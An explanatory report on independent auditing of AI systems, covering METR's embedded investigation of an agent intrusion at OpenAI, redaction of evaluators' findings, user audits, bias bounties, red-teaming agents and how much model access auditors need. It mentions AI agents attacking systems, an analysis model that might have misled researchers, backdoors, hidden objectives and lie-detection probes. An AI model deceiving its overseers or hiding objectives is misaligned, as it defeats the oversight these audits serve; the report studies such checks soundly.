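Within those limits, the extra visits greatly improved the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers reported that the set was incomplete. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board, and the two sets together contained about 1,300. To check for gaps, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

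The researchers could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and they had to request data from OpenAI's systems instead of searching for it themselves. They also had far more text than three people could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the attackers. The researchers caught several mistakes in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

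OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version of the report, and removed some details about how the main model was trained. METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and it said that none was important to its conclusions apart from those marked in the text.

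METR also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, METR says it relies on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected how it drafted and redacted the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

### Familiarity, redaction and unusable evidence

That footnote suggests that the social pressure on government inspectors can also affect embedded evaluators. METR felt it during an unpaid six-day investigation, and a team that stayed for years would probably feel more. Company staff may also change their behaviour, for example by moving awkward conversations to channels that evaluators cannot see. Where rotating evaluators is impractical, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review their findings.

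METR has criticised Anthropic despite having close access to the company. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR disagreed with Anthropic again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These reviews show that an evaluator with privileged access can still publish unwelcome conclusions, though not whether it softened others.

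Redaction is a more visible problem. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what it implies.

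This assessment began a month before Amodei's essay, so its terms may differ from those for the team that Anthropic announced in October. But Amodei's list of permitted redactions includes anything commercially sensitive, which could cover much of the same evidence. Even if Anthropic cannot veto a conclusion, it may be able to redact most of the evidence for it.

Access also may not settle the question. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it meant. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Other researchers cannot repeat eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic the way they can repeat a sock-puppet audit with new accounts. Hugging Face is in early talks to become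 one of Anthropic's evaluators.

### The evaluators' conditions

Evaluators have tried to answer these objections by setting terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard on independence, published an open letter on 18 September 2026. More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They ask for five things:

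1. Evaluators should control what their reports say and disclose any conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the board. Companies should have limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
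4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results. Funding should continue even if the findings are bad.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

A company would find it harder to win over several organisations than one, and employees may speak more openly in private. The condition on redaction would rule out the terms that METR and OpenAI agreed in July, which let OpenAI remove almost any non-public information. The condition might not have changed much in METR's November report. Anthropic could argue that details useful to its competitors are intellectual property, and the letter does not specify who would decide whether an interest is "critical". An evaluator could take the dispute to the board, but the board is part of the company.

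The signatories include staff of METR, Transluce and other organisations that do this work, so they are partly negotiating for themselves. They want embedding to complement wider access for independent researchers, and they call for conditions like the ones they propose to become enforceable. Developers can currently decline any of these conditions, though the draft SAFE AI Act, which provides for government evaluators, would limit that choice.

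## The case for dividing the work among many contributors

Even an auditor with excellent access has limited time, as METR's investigators found at OpenAI, and nobody has all the relevant skills and experience. Some researchers therefore want to split audits among many contributors. Specialists would each take the part they know best, users would look for harms that specialists might not recognise, and AI agents would do some of the repetitive work. Someone would still have to combine the findings and take responsibility for the result, and the proposals are often vaguer about those jobs than about the testing.

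### Governance, model and application audits

In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander and colleagues (2023) propose auditing language models, the systems behind chatbots, in three layers. They separate the layers because people can build many products on one model, and its developer cannot foresee every use.

| Layer | What the auditors do | What they need to see | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
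| Governance | Review how the developer manages risk, record how it built the model, and map who is responsible for what | The developer's staff, premises, documents and training data | The model's intended and forbidden uses |
| Model | Test how well the model performs, how it handles unexpected inputs, whether it leaks training data and how truthful it is | The model and its training data, but not the company's internal processes | A report on the model's limits |
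| Application | Check that a product is legal and suits the model's intended uses, then monitor its effects | Often only the product's outputs and public information | Records of what happened in use |

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. The model auditor finds that the underlying model often gives false information about doses. The application auditor then checks whether the chatbot's designers allowed for this weakness, perhaps by making it refuse questions about doses. If patients still receive wrong answers, the application auditor's records go back to the developer. At the next audit, the governance auditor checks whether the developer has a procedure for acting on those records.

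Different organisations could audit different layers, since the work calls for knowledge of corporate management, machine learning and the field in which people use the product. Existing institutions could do some of it. For example, the bodies that already test and certify medical devices could audit devices that contain a language model.

The layers depend on each other's results, but companies usually keep governance audits private. Mökander and colleagues suggest adapting some of the evidence for the people who build products, so the hospital's auditor would have to rely on whatever the developer released. They also leave open who should conduct the audits, listing private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profits and international organisations as possibilities. It is therefore unclear who would be responsible if all three audits were sound and the chatbot still harmed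 a patient.

### Teams that mirror the developers

A single layer may also need more skills than one auditor has. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team should match the development team role for role. If the audit team has no counterpart for a developer's role, "that role can't be audited". For example, auditors who have never prepared training data may accept a poor explanation from someone who has.

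Few organisations could assemble such a team alone, and METR's group at Anthropic has only six people. One solution is subcontracting, which Brundage and colleagues would allow. A lead auditor hires specialists, combines their findings and signs the report. Readers then know who is responsible, but the lead auditor may leave a specialist's doubts out of the summary.

In a consortium, several organisations work together and each answers for its own findings, much as the evaluators' open letter proposed. This protects dissent, but it leaves the company's board, a regulator or the public to weigh conflicting conclusions. It may also be nobody's job to notice if no member examined part of the system.

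Chiodo's rule seems too strict for audits that only measure a system's results. The researchers who tested TikTok's advertising with simulated accounts did not need to know how each engineer worked. A team that mirrors the developers may also share their assumptions about who will use a product and what could go wrong.

### What users notice

Twitter had already audited its image-cropping tool for bias when a student noticed that previews repeatedly showed only the parts of a picture with white faces, according to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021). Many other users raised concerns in 2020. Twitter then analysed the tool again and partly withdrew it (Kucenko, Dennler and He, *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, 2025).

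*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) uses the term "user-driven audits" for investigations that people carry out together without a formal organiser. Some of these audits have led companies to change or abandon an algorithm.

Users may recognise harms that specialists miss, because they have experienced something similar themselves. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and noticed that the images mainly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, and often as sad, lonely or inactive.

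Deng and colleagues built a website, also called WeAudit, to make user audits more systematic. They asked 45 university students to test Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In a 40-minute session, the students typed in descriptions, examined the resulting images and could compare the results of two descriptions side by side. They reported each problem on a form with questions about what they had seen, why it might be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like without the problem. The students then had three weeks to discuss the reports online.

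Participants submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different descriptions. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until they looked at those of "Indian people", which were much better quality. Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry read some of the reports and said the reports would help developers understand and reduce harms.

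This is limited evidence that users find what specialists miss. No specialist team audited the same model for comparison, and some of the "overlooked" harms were ones the students had missed at first. The researchers chose students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version of the system, so the study provides little evidence of how well the system would work for the people it is mainly meant to help.

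Combining the reports was difficult too. The researchers recruited 84 people through Prolific, an online platform for study participants, to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers understood why a report's author thought the images were harmful. But in a few cases, the whole research team understood the problem and most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that the people who wrote these reports belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. A majority vote could therefore discard the reports that make user audits worthwhile. Discussion may work better in such cases, because people can explain why they disagree.

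Users can also direct a much larger audit. In a study by Lam and colleagues (2022), people without technical training used a tool called IndieLabel to audit a model that classifies text as toxic or harmless. The user labels a small sample and the tool predicts how they would label the rest of the dataset, so one person can audit far more text than they could read. The user can then look for patterns, collect evidence and write a report for the people who make decisions about the model. *MonitrLLM* (2026) credits this work with showing that community members can lead an investigation of a whole system with suitable tools. But some of the labels are predictions, so an apparent disagreement between a user and the model may be an error in IndieLabel's prediction.

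Companies often recruit user auditors through general crowdwork platforms, which may not produce the best results, according to *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026). Researchers have paid less attention to building audit tools for particular communities and the harms they experience.

### Bias bounties

A bias bounty offers outsiders money for finding bias in an AI system, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Kucenko and colleagues searched for such programmes in late 2024 and found only five, all run by American organisations. The disclosed prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000 per contest.

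Twitter ran the first bias bounty in 2021, to test its image-cropping tool. Entrants had one week to describe a harm and submit code that reproduced it, and four judges scored the entries. The US Department of Defense later asked members of the public to look for bias in a language model through a chat window, which required no coding. The winner, a security professional, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!"

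Most winners across the programmes had technical or other quantitative backgrounds, so bounties may attract a narrower range of people than user audits. The scoring can also influence which problems contestants investigate. Twitter's judges gave more points for harms that affected more people. The Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against AI bias, objected that this discouraged people from investigating harms to small groups, such as trans people.

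Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose replacing the judges with a statistical test. It works as follows:

1. A contributor identifies a group for which the existing model makes too many errors, and submits a new model that does better for that group.
2. The organiser tests both models on data it has held back from contributors, and calculates the improvement.
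3. If the improvement is large enough, the organiser accepts the submission. It uses the new model for members of the group and keeps the existing model for everyone else.
4. If the change makes the system worse for a group that an earlier submission had helped, the organiser goes back to the earlier model for that group.

Contributors have to submit a better model to prove that a system's errors are avoidable. A face-recognition system, for instance, may perform badly on photographs of covered faces because the task is hard.

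The test uses this measure:

Improvement = group's share of the data × (old error rate − new error rate)

If the group makes up 10% of the data and the new model reduces the group's error rate from 30% to 20%, the error rate for the whole population falls by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or one percentage point. The organiser can pay contributors in proportion to this reduction. Since the overall error rate cannot fall below zero, the organiser can also calculate the most it might have to pay in total.

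The organiser chooses a tolerance, ε, and accepts a submission if the measured improvement is at least three-quarters of ε. If ε is 0.01, the threshold is 0.0075, and the submission in the example passes. But a submission about a group that makes up less than 0.75% of the data could never pass, even if the old model were wrong about every member and the new one were always right. The test can therefore leave out small groups, as Twitter's scoring did.

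A lower threshold would include smaller groups but require much more data. Each decision reveals a little about the held-back data, and contributors might use these clues to design submissions that do well only on that data. To guard against this, Globus-Harris and colleagues calculate how many records the organiser needs:

n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³

Here n is the number of held-back records, U is the maximum number of submissions, and δ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The guarantee is that every accepted submission makes a true improvement of at least half of ε, and that no rejected submission would have made an improvement of ε or more. For 1,000 submissions, a 5% risk of failure and an ε of 0.01, the organiser would need about 690 million records. A more complicated method would reduce that number roughly tenfold. The formula covers the worst case, so a smaller dataset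 might be enough in practice, but the organiser would lose the guarantee.

The procedure also cannot correct a dataset that represents a group badly or lacks the information needed to make good predictions about it. If nobody can improve the results for a group after many attempts, the organiser may need to collect better data. A contributor who finds a real problem but cannot build a better model earns nothing, which excludes most of the people user audits try to reach.

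Kucenko and colleagues report that in a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, the teams that combined their own analysis with automated searches did better than those that relied on automation alone. People may therefore still be useful when software can do much of the searching.

### AI agents as audit workers

AI agents could take on some of the work without the user having to build a model. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that divides each audit between people and agents. The agents help with the work that takes the most time or imagination, while people keep the decisions that depend most on context.

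| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Choose test messages | An agent suggests messages, which a person can use, edit or ignore |
| Read the replies and decide what to try next | A person |
| Identify failures | An agent flags possible failures, which a person confirms or dismisses |
| Write a report | An agent writes a draft, which a person edits and submits |
| Group the findings from many audits | An agent |
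| Decide which findings matter | Someone responsible for evaluating the AI system |

The researchers tested the system with 71 students, most of whom had never tried to make an AI model misbehave. Each student spent 12 minutes auditing a shopping assistant with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it. About half did the unaided audit first. On average, 14.2% of a student's test messages caused a failure with help, compared with 4.0% without it. But 35 students caused no failures in either audit.

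The agents also helped individual students try a wider range of attacks, with an average of 3.3 types instead of 2.5. But the class had already tried every type without help, so the agents mainly spread the same ideas to more people. That is less useful for discovering something that nobody in a large group has thought of. Some students said they wrote their own messages in a similar style after seeing the suggestions.

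The higher success rate is hard to interpret because the students decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, and the agents may have influenced those decisions. The agent that looked for failures flagged 275 of 310 replies, or 89%, but the students counted only 51 attacks as successful. If the students were right, at least 224 of the 275 flags, or 81%, were false alarms.

The students may not have been right, though. They kept the agent's description of the type of failure for 264 of the flagged replies, and submitted 150 of 160 draft reports unchanged. One student admitted thinking less about reports written with AI. No independent expert checked the replies, so the agent's true error rate is unknown. The agents and the shopping assistant also all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so they may have shared blind spots.

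These results weaken the idea that a person remains in charge simply because they make the final decision. People can develop their own ideas from a suggested test message, but a completed report encourages them to accept conclusions already drawn for them. Park and colleagues recommend recording which parts an agent wrote, what the human auditor changed and which version of each agent they used. Such a record would at least show whether anyone had reviewed the agent's work.

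The four industry practitioners the researchers interviewed wanted to check the agents as well. They asked when the agents' methods were last updated, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the assistant. One said their job was now "to manage the red teaming agents", meaning agents that attack a system to find its weaknesses.

### Unpaid labour and repeated reports

Dividing an audit among members of the public can shift work to people who receive little in return. Students in the WeAudit study tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report they submitted. Paying per report would ignore most of that work, while paying for time could reward people who only pretended to test the system. Some students who submitted few reports wrote ones that practitioners considered especially valuable.

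Contests leave even more work unpaid. Twitter rewarded five entries, but about 25 entrants received nothing, and neither did the users whose complaints had exposed the problem. Participants may also have to view or invent disturbing material. At a workshop on bias bounties, queer participants warned that taking part could reveal someone's identity against their wishes. Deng and colleagues call for fair pay, rules that protect user auditors from harmful content, and legal protection for people who audit companies' systems.

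Better pay would not necessarily produce better reports. Kucenko and colleagues warn that very large prizes may attract many people who investigate superficially and submit false reports, each of which somebody has to check. Stricter entry requirements would reduce the checking, but could exclude people without coding experience who have noticed something new.

Many contributors may also find the same harms. Race and gender made up 69% of the labels that students using WeAudit chose for affected groups, and no report combined disability with education, or age with income. Students who looked at more of the site's examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried, but many of these reports were variations on the examples. Several independent reports of the same harm can make the finding more credible, but they don't uncover harms that nobody has examined.

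To counter this, the website showed students which topics others had neglected. Twelve of the 45 students said this encouraged them to explore those topics, and one chose to investigate images of disabled people as a result. A practitioner suggested bonus payments for reports in categories that nobody had yet covered. This seems a better use of money than a larger prize for the most common harms, but someone has to know the categories in advance.

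### Failures between the parts

Contributors who each do their own part well can still miss a failure that arises where the parts meet. For example, a model auditor might leave a safety filter for the application auditor to test, while the application auditor assumes the model auditor has already tested it.

In *Data Patching*, Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found a similar problem in public and private services in Bangladesh. They interviewed 41 people who had struggled to use a record from one institution at another, such as an educational certificate or a medical report. Both institutions had often followed their own rules, so each could have passed a separate audit. People paid gatekeepers or collected the same evidence again to make up for the missing connection. These efforts sometimes failed because the institutions had no common standard or because nobody was responsible for the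 link between them.

Rahman and colleagues studied citizens' records rather than AI models, but their work shows why adding more auditors may not be enough. They propose audits that follow a citizen's case from one institution to the next. An AI audit could similarly follow a user's request through the model, the filters and the product, with one lead auditor responsible for how these parts connect. That auditor would need the authority to demand evidence from every company involved, and an ordinary contract with one company would not provide it.

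Another problem with user audits and bounties is that the people who find a fault usually have no power to get it fixed. The practitioners who read the WeAudit reports said they might prioritise findings that surprised other users, since those were likely to attract attention on social media. Deng and colleagues worry that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people affected. The researchers who held the workshop on queer perspectives argued that bounties cannot be effective unless the affected communities own them.

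## How much access an auditor needs

A student who reports a biased image and an evaluator using a company laptop can both find faults in an AI system, but only the evaluator might be able to inspect the inside of the model. Companies resist giving outsiders this access because it exposes their secrets. Researchers disagree about how much an auditor loses without it.

### The dispute over black-box access

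Cen and Alur argue that an auditor should at least have black-box access, which means being able to query the model. They compare this with access to the training data, the training procedure and the model's untrained structure, none of which shows how the finished product will behave. Queries produce evidence about the product itself, and an auditor can repeat the same test after the developer redesigns the model.

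Cen and Alur add that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This is true only if the company answers the auditor with the same system its customers use.

Cen and Alur's idea of treating an audit as a hypothesis test also helps to decide whether an auditor needs more access. Once the auditor has fixed the criterion, the presumption and the acceptable error rate, it is clearer what information is missing. A bias audit under New York's Local Law 144, for example, requires knowing what sort of people apply, but probably not how the tool scores them. Checking whether a model has "unlearned" someone's personal data may take deeper access. Cen and Alur also accept that an auditor cannot learn from queries what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

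Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too limited for a rigorous audit. They argue that a model has so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and can easily miss a rare failure such as a backdoor, where a particular trigger makes the model misbehave. An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output and use this to search for harmful inputs directly. Some of the most effective attacks on closed models, including GPT-4, began as white-box attacks on open models that researchers then tried on the closed ones.

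White-box access can also help to show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers to suit the user's politics. Queries can only produce more examples in which it does not. Showing that the model's internal activations contain no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal would be much stronger evidence, though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for doing this are still imperfect.

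*Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), a blog post by a commercial auditor, rejects their argument. It argues that an audit has to establish whether a system is harming people, while finding the cause is a job for the engineers who repair it. It adds that an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to look for faults that are easy to fix. The author also uses all the available historical records to avoid guessing which inputs matter.

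That reply works well for a hiring tool with years of recorded decisions, but less well for an unreleased model, which has no such history, or for rare misuse that the records may not contain. The two sides are partly describing different audits. Cen and Alur's main example is a law on hiring, while many of Casper and colleagues' strongest examples concern attackers and hidden abilities.

Developers still decide who gets access to frontier models, as Brundage and colleagues note. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), companies are becoming more secretive as competition increases, which makes black-box methods more attractive. This secrecy is a good reason to improve those methods, but it does not show that they are sufficient.

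### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what each resource adds to an audit. (Cen also co-wrote the argument for black-box access as a minimum.) In their experiments, a small neural network called a probe plays the auditor. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose something to audit and a way to score the auditor's accuracy.
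2. They collect models or replies for which they already know the right answer.
3. They train a probe with a fixed amount of access, data and computing power, and test it on cases it has not seen.
4. They repeat this for every combination of the three resources.
5. They look for combinations that score equally well. If a probe with little access and a lot of data does as well as one with more access and less data, an auditor could trade one for the other.

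At the lowest level of access, an auditor sees only the model's final answer. The next level adds the numerical score or word probabilities behind that answer. Further levels add the hidden layers, which are the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, starting with those closest to the output.

| Task | Models | Data | Size of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
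| Detect when a developer returns the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect whether a model's reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

Data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating the fairness gap. Larger probes reduced the average distance between the estimated and true gaps by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large.

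This result is unsurprising because the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate the two groups' averages. The benefit of computing power may partly reflect the experiment's design, since the probe had to learn from examples how to use queries to estimate the gap between the groups, whereas a human auditor can subtract one rate from the other.

Access mattered most for detecting substituted answers. For example, an auditor might submit a loan application that the model would refuse, and the company might return the model's approval of a similar one. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.50 is no better than chance.

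Probes that saw only the decisions scored about 0.50, however much data or computing power they had, because a "yes" looks the same whichever application produced it. On average, seeing the numerical score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Even with every layer visible, the average score was only about 0.69, so a typical probe would rank nearly a third of the pairs wrongly. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

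For lie detection, the researchers used transcripts from a benchmark called Liars' Bench. Each language model had to label a statement true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

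The hidden layer nearest the output provided nearly all the benefit of access. It raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that layer, 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. The layer and 3,000 transcripts together gave 0.98. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where extra data could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

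These high scores did not carry over to other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, the model pretended not to know an answer because the user had expressed a harmful intention, and in another, it chose a different answer under pressure from the one it gave in neutral conditions. On the second task, the probes for Llama and Mistral fell to about chance, and access to hidden layers gave slightly worse results than access to word probabilities alone. The probes may have learned to recognise signs that a model was following an instruction to deceive, which would not help when it lied for another reason.

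The exact scores deserve some caution. Two of the tasks used small classifiers trained on invented data with five features, and the lie detection results come from a single benchmark. The charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen by their results on the test data, so they overstate how well an auditor could expect the probes to perform. But a different method might do better with the same resources. The study also did not test access to weights, further training of the model or internal documents, so much of Casper and colleagues' case remains untested.

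In the auditing game described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not. This is some evidence for deeper access, but because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, it is unclear from the comparison which mattered more. One team may also have been more skilled.

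### What privacy protection does to an audit

Many audits of public services rely on records of past decisions, and the organisation holding them may remove or alter information to protect privacy. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, simulates audits to see how such changes affect the findings.

The researchers trained two models for an auditor to examine. One used records of 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia to predict who would reoffend within three years. The other used 221,702 records to predict which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They built each model with 70% of the records, and the auditor used the rest to look for racial disparities. The researchers then made the auditor's data worse in various ways and compared the results with those of an audit using the full data. They repeated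 the experiments with 100 random splits of the records.

| What the auditor receives | What happened |
|---|---|
| Totals for each group, with random noise added | Results were generally accurate, except with small samples or very heavy noise |
| A small sample of records | When the true gap was 7 percentage points, over 10% of samples of 1,000 pointed to the wrong group as disadvantaged; with samples of 500, 25% did |
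| Records without some of the information the model uses | Results became unreliable after the loss of five to seven minor items in the parole case, and two or three in the insurance case |
| Records with gaps for the disadvantaged group | With 1% of the values missing from the most important items, only 72% of estimates stayed within the range of the full audit |
| Synthetic records that imitate the real ones | Every generator understated real disparities, and one always suggested that the groups were treated equally |

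The noise in the first row comes from differential privacy, a technique that makes it hard to tell from a published total whether any particular person is in the data. A setting called ε (epsilon) controls the amount of noise, and a lower value gives stronger protection. With the method in these simulations, the noise added to each count has this standard deviation:

√2 / ε

Suppose again that a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 men. If ε is 0.5, the noise is typically about three people, so the published rate stays close to 30%. If ε is 0.05, the noise is about 28 people, which could easily turn 30% into 16% or 44%. In a group of 20,000, the same noise would change the rate by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

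Noisy totals can therefore protect individuals and still reveal a disparity. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals, without added noise, to investigate an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But an auditor with only totals cannot examine a group the organisation left out, or work out why a disparity exists. Zaccour and colleagues want organisations to publish such totals as a minimum and also give auditors secure access to individual records.

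An auditor who has records but cannot use the model can try to build a copy of it. In the simulations, this worked when the auditor knew the model's type and settings, but it took far more data. The parole audit would have needed about 160% more records to be nearly as reliable as the audit on the full data. Few auditors are likely to have that much data and also know those details about a model that its owner will not let them query.

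*Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a plain-language summary, says that incomplete data is more likely to hide a disparity than to exaggerate one, and concludes that people should take a worrying finding seriously even if the data is imperfect. The researchers' results support this for synthetic records and for missing information about a strongly biased model. But small samples sometimes pointed to the wrong group, and gaps in one group's records could make a fair model look biased.

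Real auditors may face worse conditions than the simulated ones, who knew everyone's race and whether each prediction proved correct, and who compared only two groups. The researchers also created the strongly biased examples by reassigning people from one racial group to the other. Auditors who want to study smaller groups, such as older Black women, would need more data, but people in those groups are often easier to identify and may need more protection.

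### Secrets on both sides

Companies have commercial secrets to protect as well as personal data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers may want to hide and why. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, so their weights are worth stealing. Design details could help a competitor get the same performance from less computing power, and details of the safety measures could help attackers get around them. A company might also have less respectable motives, such as concealing its training data to avoid copyright claims, or being vague about versions so that it can show auditors a safer model than the one it sells.

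Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues say in *How Much Access Is Needed to Audit an AI System?* (2023) that anyone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct a model, so a limit on queries may be appropriate. But Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that a low limit would harm fairness audits most, and that access to the model's hidden layers would not make up for having fewer queries.

Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors deeper access with less risk of leaks. The company could run the auditor's analyses on its own servers, so that the weights stay there. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock version of the model, or work on site under strict confidentiality rules. They also point out that developers regularly recruit each other's staff, who may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know.

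Bucknall and colleagues object that these arrangements protect only the company. Auditors also have secrets, and an arrangement that lets the company approve or run every test may expose them. Let P be the information that each side wants to keep private and R the information that it requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists if both of these sets contain something:

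P_M ∩ R_E (what the owner wants to hide and the evaluator needs)

P_E ∩ R_M (what the evaluator wants to hide and the owner needs)

The evaluator may need the training data, which the owner wants to keep private. The owner may want to check that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, and the easiest way is to watch the tests, which reveals the questions to the owner.

If the test questions end up in the training data, a later model may score well because it has seen the answers. A developer who knows the test method can also improve the score without improving the model. Volkswagen did something similar when it gave its cars software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

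Evaluators who send their questions through a company's programming interface have to trust the company not to keep a record of them. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, were unwilling to send their fully private questions this way, so they made a "semi-private" set for commercial models. Embedding evaluators in the company does not solve this problem, and those who work on a company laptop may find it even harder to keep a test secret. Evaluators also have little power to demand better terms, because most work under voluntary agreements, as METR did at OpenAI.

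Auditors can benefit from sharing their method with the company. After an early evaluation by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the company could provide much of the same help by giving evaluators more access and information. They think the greater independence may be worth it even if evaluators repeat some work the company has already done.

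A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each only what it needed to know, though both would have to trust it. Secure hardware might eventually do the same job, but in an early demonstration it could run only benchmark tests, and the evaluator still saw the model's architecture. Other improvements would be much easier. A company could give each version of a model an identifying number that reveals nothing about its design, so that auditors could specify which version they had tested. It could also share output probabilities, which make results more precise for the same number of queries, and forbid auditors by contract from using them to reconstruct the model.

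### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could find out what a particular kind of audit needs by planting known faults in full-size AI systems. One system might mark down women's CVs, another might pursue a hidden objective, and a third might switch to a different model after the test. Other systems would have no planted fault, so that the researchers could count false alarms. The researchers would randomly assign audit teams different combinations of access, queries and time, without telling them which fault to look for, and record what each team found and how much confidential information it had seen.

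Randomly assigning auditors to levels of access would separate the effect of access from differences in skill, but only with many audits. Suppose teams find half of the planted faults with black-box access and 80% with white-box access. The study would need about 40 independent audits at each level of access to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few organisations could supply so many expert teams. AI agents could carry out most of the audits, and human teams could repeat a sample to check whether access helped humans by a similar amount.

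Some of the faults would have to differ from any the auditors had practised on, because the lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. The organisers would also need control of a frontier model, so a developer would have to cooperate or a regulator would have to require it.

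## Whether auditors paid by the company report truthfully

An auditor with full access may still have reasons to soften the report. The most obvious is that the company pays the auditor, but an auditor can depend on a company in at least five other ways.

| What the auditor depends on | How it could affect the report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | A harsh report could cost the auditor repeat business | Anthropic will pay Accenture for its embedded evaluation |
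| Selection | The company can pick a firm known to be lenient | A company looks for the easiest bias audit |
| Future access | The company can decline to invite the auditor back | METR did not want its OpenAI report to discourage other invitations |
| Jobs | The auditor may want to work for the company, or may just have left it | An evaluator discusses a job with the company during the audit |
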